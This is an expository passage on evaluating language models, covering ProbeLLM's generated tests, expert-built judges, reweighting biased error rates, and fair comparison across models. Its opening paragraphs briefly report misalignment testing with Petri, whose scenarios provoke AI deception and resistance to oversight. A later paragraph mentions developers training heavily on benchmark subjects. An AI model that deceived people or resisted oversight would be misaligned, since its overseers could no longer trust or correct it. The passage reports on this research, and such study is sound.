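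Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check each reply for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

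Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the rankings agree and don't choose between them. A model that behaves well in everyday conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high. A cheap test on public data would then help predict behaviour in dangerous situations that it doesn't include. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday faults, such as invented facts or badly judged refusals. Both rankings would then measure general quality, and neither would reveal much about serious misconduct.

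The rankings may also agree partly because newer models tended to do better on both tests, which could make two otherwise unrelated measures produce similar rankings. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. Comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's scores for deception or resistance to oversight alone, among models of similar age, would help decide between the explanations.

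## What is gained and lost when tests are no longer tied to one benchmark's format?

Without a benchmark's format, a developer can test a model on subjects and kinds of request that no benchmark covers. But a format such as four-option multiple choice makes scoring exact, provides a known score for random guessing, and gives every model the same questions. A program that writes its own tests has to provide these advantages in another way or do without them.

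### Adding chemistry to ProbeLLM

Huang and colleagues add a chemistry tool to ProbeLLM to show how it could be extended to a new domain. Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms. Ethanol can be CCO or OCC, depending on which end the writer starts from, so a program that compared the strings directly could mark a correct answer wrong. The new tool converts both strings into one standard form using RDKit, a chemistry package that ProbeLLM's built-in Python tool can't run.

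The extension needs only a short piece of code. A specification describes the tool and its inputs to the language model, a handler runs RDKit and returns either the standard string or an error message, and a registry connects the two. The search code stays the same, which is good evidence that the search doesn't depend on the domain. Huang and colleagues provide the code but report no chemistry tests, so it is plausible but unproven that ProbeLLM would find a model's real weaknesses in chemistry.

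Which answers count as correct now depends partly on the tool's settings. One setting controls whether the string records how the atoms are arranged in space. The amino acid alanine, for example, has two mirror-image forms, which get different strings when the setting is on but both become CC(N)C(=O)O when it is off. If a question asks for the form found in proteins and the setting is off, a target model that gives the other form will pass. A benchmark's author would settle this once, in the answer key, but in ProbeLLM a language model chooses the setting each time it calls the tool. The tool also can't check whether the reference answer names the right molecule.

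### Teaching a judge what a good answer is

Many domains have no equivalent of RDKit, so a judge has to decide what counts as a good answer. Building one can take a lot of work. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) build judges for subjects such as news, where the right answer depends partly on professional judgement. Senior experts explain in interviews how they assess real AI responses, a small group turns the explanations into written standards, other experts label responses by those standards, and engineers adjust the judge until its labels are similar to the experts'. The interviews alone took several hundred hours across domains.

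Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether a capable model could skip these steps. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the task and some examples, and had each build its own judge of the sources that news answers cite. They used Cohen's κ to measure how well each judge agreed with experts on which sources were bad, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79, Codex's 0.30 and Claude Code's 0.03.

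This comparison favours the expert-guided judge, because the agents never received the experts' definition of a bad source. That definition included commercial content and state-controlled outlets. But a developer who moves a testing program into a new domain also lacks such a definition. Even the expert-guided judge's scores for whole responses correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores. Goldfarb and colleagues expect to need new experts, standards and topics for each further domain.

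ProbeLLM's results with five differently formatted benchmarks are direct evidence that one program can save much of the work of writing tests. People still have to define a correct answer wherever the program can't look up a fact or run code.

### Are new questions harder to memorise?

Writing a question minutes before a test keeps its exact wording out of the training data, but the answer may still be there. ProbeLLM's Micro search often rewords a seed and keeps its answer, so a model that has memorised the seed will probably pass. Macro's questions on new topics offer more protection. A direct test would train a copy of a model on the seeds and compare its score on the generated questions with the original model's, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test. The closest evidence comes from the earlier work on soft contamination, in which training on duplicates of a benchmark's items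 mostly didn't raise scores on related benchmarks.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) warns that developers who know which subjects a test covers may train heavily on them and neglect others. A program that accepts any seed may also discourage this by making the subjects harder to predict, but not if everyone keeps using the same public benchmarks as seeds.

The evidence for more realistic tests is stronger, but it comes from a different method. Williams and colleagues found that replayed conversations predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour better than OpenAI's difficult prompts did. Those conversations contained real users' messages, so the result provides little evidence about generated questions. ProbeLLM's questions must have definite answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended requests to future work.

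### The seed still matters

ProbeLLM doesn't need a benchmark's format, but its results still depend heavily on the seeds. The main experiments used the same generator, judge and number of tests for every benchmark. The table gives error rates for three of the target models.

| Source of seeds | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | 65% | 70% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71% | 65% | 59% |
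| MBPP | 90% | 76% | 78% |
| HellaSwag | 75% | 71% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA | 78% | 56% | 69% |

Llama's error rate is 19 points higher with MBPP seeds than with SuperGLUE seeds. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, have nearly the same average error rate, but GPT-4o mini looks much worse than Phi-4 with HellaSwag seeds and better with TruthfulQA seeds. Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so chance may explain part of these gaps. A developer who replaces the benchmarks with customers' prompts would probably see different error rates again, so choosing those prompts takes as much care as choosing a benchmark.

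### What a fixed format provides

On MMLU, random guessing earns about 25%, so a score of 30% shows very little knowledge. ProbeLLM can leave a question open or turn it into a multiple-choice or true-or-false item, and the mix can differ between searches, so the score from guessing can differ too. A guesser would score about 25% if half the tests were true-or-false and the rest were open, but only about 5% if a tenth were true-or-false. The published error rates don't adjust for this difference.

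People can also take a fixed test, which gives a human score to compare with the model's. A test that a program has just written has no human score yet, so if a model fails 40% of the questions, we don't know whether an expert would fail 5% of them or 50%.

Tests are also harder to repeat. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with MBPP seeds in two sets of experiments and got error rates of 76% and 65%. With MMLU seeds, Macro wrote 54% of the questions in one experiment and 16% in the other. The second set may have used a different generator. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that adaptive selection gives models different sequences of tests, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. They recommend keeping complete logs. A log lets another researcher ask the same questions again, but not necessarily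 repeat the search, because the generator or the web pages it used may have changed.

The judge can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that upgrading a judge to a newer version from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. One version became unavailable during the study. The study recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of responses. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Such shifts are probably smaller in ProbeLLM, where the judge only compares an answer with a reference.

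*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends comparing a new judge with the old one before the new judge scores anything important. A developer can correct for a new judge that is uniformly stricter, but if it ranks the responses differently, no overall correction will recover the old scores, and the developer has to rescore the old responses.

### From the search's error rate to the real one

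Suppose that a model fails 2% of the time on 90% of users' prompts, and 40% of the time on the other 10%, which concern a weak area. Its true failure rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

A search that spends 80% of its tests on the weak area will report

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.324, or 32.4%.

To recover the true rate, the developer can weight each test by its prompt type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the tests. The calculation below uses 1,000 tests.

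| Type of prompt | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 200 | 4 | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 18 |
| Weak area | 10% | 800 | 320 | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 40 |

The total is 58 weighted failures in 1,000 tests, or 5.8%. The search provides every number in this calculation except the shares of use. With the same test results, the true rate would be 3.9% if the weak area made up 5% of use and 9.6% if it made up 20%. The shares can't be inferred from the number of tests in each area, because the program chose those numbers. A developer can estimate the shares from a random sample of conversations, but outsiders usually have no such sample.

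Even when the shares are known, the weighted estimate can still be wrong if the questions within an area are unlike those that users ask. ProbeLLM builds on questions that the target has already failed, so its questions about the weak area may be unusually hard. If the target fails 70% of them instead of 40%, the weighted estimate rises to 8.8%. Ling and colleagues describe methods that correct for such selection when a program picks items from a fixed pool with known probabilities. The probabilities of ProbeLLM's questions are unknown because it always picks the node with the highest score and a language model then writes the question.

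The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 prompts drawn at random, because only 200 tests represent 90% of use. If only 20 of the 1,000 tests were ordinary prompts, each of those 20 would have a weight of 45. About two-thirds of the time, none of them would fail and the estimate would be about 4.0%. A single failure would raise it to 8.5%.

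*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared weighted estimates with direct counts of failures. The estimates were far too low where the sample covered the relevant cases least well, unless one rare failure happened to appear, which made them far too high. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) treats extreme weights as a warning that the sample doesn't cover the prompts of interest. Its suggestions include testing the affected prompts directly and capping the weights, though capping introduces bias.

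A developer can also keep the two tasks apart from the start, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, do at Google DeepMind. Let f(x) be the severity of the model's error on input x, and p(x) the probability of that input in the test distribution. One task is to estimate the average,

S = ∫ f(x)p(x) dx,

and the other is to find the inputs for which f(x) is at least some threshold λ. Their program chooses inputs by a different rule for each task. For the average, it picks the input expected to reduce the uncertainty most, and it often gets within 1% of the true value after testing between 1 and 27 inputs. It needs so few because it learns from other models' past results. In these experiments, though, p(x) describes a benchmark's questions, so the program estimates a benchmark score. To estimate prevalence, it would need a p(x) that describes real use.

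### Why separate searches can't rank two models

Suppose a second model fails 8% of the time on every kind of prompt. Users will see more failures from it than from the model in the example, which fails only 5.8% of the time for them. But a search will find a failure rate of about 8% in the second model, whichever prompts it covers, and 32.4% in the first. A buyer who compared the two search results would choose the second model, which is worse for users. More tests wouldn't help, because the rate found by the search and the rate users see come from different mixtures of prompts.

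Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that reported rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities they estimate are comparable and each rate validly measures its own quantity. They give the example of a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be an unsound comparison with any number of patients.

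Separate searches can still compare how easily one program finds failures in each model, if they use the same seeds, generator, judge and number of tests. That comparison is useful to anyone worried about people deliberately looking for a model's faults. But GPT-4o mini's two results with MBPP seeds differ by 11 points, so a developer would need to run several searches on each model before trusting a gap of that size. Even then, the results wouldn't show which model fails its users less often.

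A common set of questions also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models score 70% and 75% on the same 500 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 75 of those questions. The five-point gap then has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 if each model had answered its own 500 questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to any number of models. Six models form 15 pairs, so a few gaps may look significant by chance unless the analysis accounts for the number of comparisons.

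### Pooling the tests

A developer can fix this by combining the tests from both searches into one fixed set and giving the whole set to both models. The developer can then compare the results item by item, and people can take the same test.

However, the pool is biased against the models that the program searched. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally good, and each fails 40% of the questions that another has failed. The program finds 100 questions that A fails and 100 that B fails, and pools them. If both models give the same answers again, A fails its own 100 questions and 40 of B's, or 70% of the pool, and B also fails 70%. C fails 40%, and looks much better only because the program didn't search it for failures. Including the questions that A and B passed would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the search concentrated on their weak areas.

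Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how filtering out easy questions changes the ranking of 18 models. They filtered four datasets using one model at a time, then ranked all the models on the remaining questions. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. These models are much older and smaller than current ones, but newer models should be affected too, because the cause is how the questions were selected.

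On the two datasets that include each annotator's labels, the stronger filters also kept more of the questions that annotators disagreed on. A pool of failures may likewise contain many ambiguous questions, so someone should check the questions before freezing the set.

Using models to select test questions can favour those models as well as disadvantage them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused. Because this could favour those five families, *JMedEthicBench* compared 15 of their models with three from outside them. The check is worth copying, although three models is a small control group.

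Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of models to select the questions. A developer could also compare A and B only on questions that the program found by searching other models. This is fairer, but it leaves out the failures unique to A or B, which searching them was meant to find. Once the set of questions is fixed, it is also a static benchmark, so contamination and saturation become problems again.

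### Putting different questions on one scale

An evaluator can compare two models that answered different questions if the difficulty of each question is known. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has many models answer every question in a benchmark and uses their answers to place the questions on one scale of difficulty. A later model can then answer only a selection suited to its ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) ranks models this way with about 20 questions per model and does better than random selection. However, its own rule for a confident ranking would usually require 30 to 100 questions.

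*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that adaptive selection can cut the number of items about a hundredfold on some safety benchmarks. It suggests fixed subsets for shared leaderboards. All three methods draw on questions that other models have already answered, but no such answers exist for a question that ProbeLLM has just written.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, extend the idea to new questions. They use the formula that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items, in which the chance of passing depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Nine reference models answer each item 40 times, and their results set its difficulty. A new model first takes items from this bank. If it is too strong or too weak for them, a program writes new items by adding complications, such as a length limit,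 to a plain request. The program looks for items that the model passes about half the time, with a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the pass rate. The reward is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the model always passes or always fails. The reference models then answer the new items, which puts them on the same scale.

If one model passes half the items of difficulty 1 and another passes half the items of difficulty 2, both have a raw score of 50%, but the second model is more able and would pass about 73% of the first model's items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) likewise points out that equal leaderboard scores on different sets of questions can mean different levels of ability.

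The scale is least reliable for a model far stronger than all nine reference models. If a new item's difficulty is four units above the ability of the best reference model, that reference model has about a 2% chance of passing on each attempt and nearly an even chance of failing all 40. The results would show that the item is very hard without giving a good estimate of its difficulty.

A single scale also hides the failures that ProbeLLM looks for. If a strong model has a weakness that weaker models don't share, it fails items that they pass, which doesn't fit the formula. Wang and colleagues use a separate scale for each of four categories, including sycophancy and following instructions, but each scale can still hide such a weakness within its category. Their method is better than a search like ProbeLLM's for comparing models, but worse for finding one model's weaknesses.

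### Keeping part of the test fixed

Goldfarb and colleagues combine fixed and fresh prompts in one test. They aim to keep 65% of the prompts from one round to the next and replace the rest as the subject changes. They fix the core set before each round and don't alter it in response to models' results, which avoids the bias of an adaptive search. The prompts come from real users, experts and a generator. The researchers don't publish the prompts, so that developers can't train for them, but testing a hosted model still sends the prompts to its developer.

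With 200 prompts, 130 core prompts would stay and 70 would change. Suppose a model correctly answers 104 of the core prompts and 56 of the others, scoring 80%. In the next round, its successor correctly answers 110 of the core prompts but only 42 of the new ones, scoring 76%. The overall score has fallen, although the successor did better on the core prompts, the only ones given to both models. Either the new prompts are harder, or the successor is worse at the subjects they cover. If the old model is still available, running it on the 70 new prompts would separate these explanations.

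Goldfarb and colleagues don't report testing other proportions, so 65% is a judgement. A larger core measures change more precisely, while a larger fresh part covers more new subjects and gives developers less to train on.

When a test changes more thoroughly, a few shared models may not be enough to connect the old scores to the new. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven systems' results on two versions of METR's Time Horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete about half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.206, so a system with twice another's time horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Adding a constant to the old results on that scale would therefore not convert them correctly. The paper recommends deciding in advance which systems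 or items to keep, and drawing them from across the range of scores and from different model families. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links each period's new items to a reference scale through shared items and includes the uncertainty of that link in later comparisons.

A developer could use ProbeLLM alongside such a test. They would estimate how common failures are from a random sample of users' prompts, compare models on a common set, and search each model separately for new failures. After someone had checked those failures, the developer could add them to the next round's fresh questions. The developer should then leave them out when comparing the searched model with its rivals, but can still use them to check whether its successor has the same faults.
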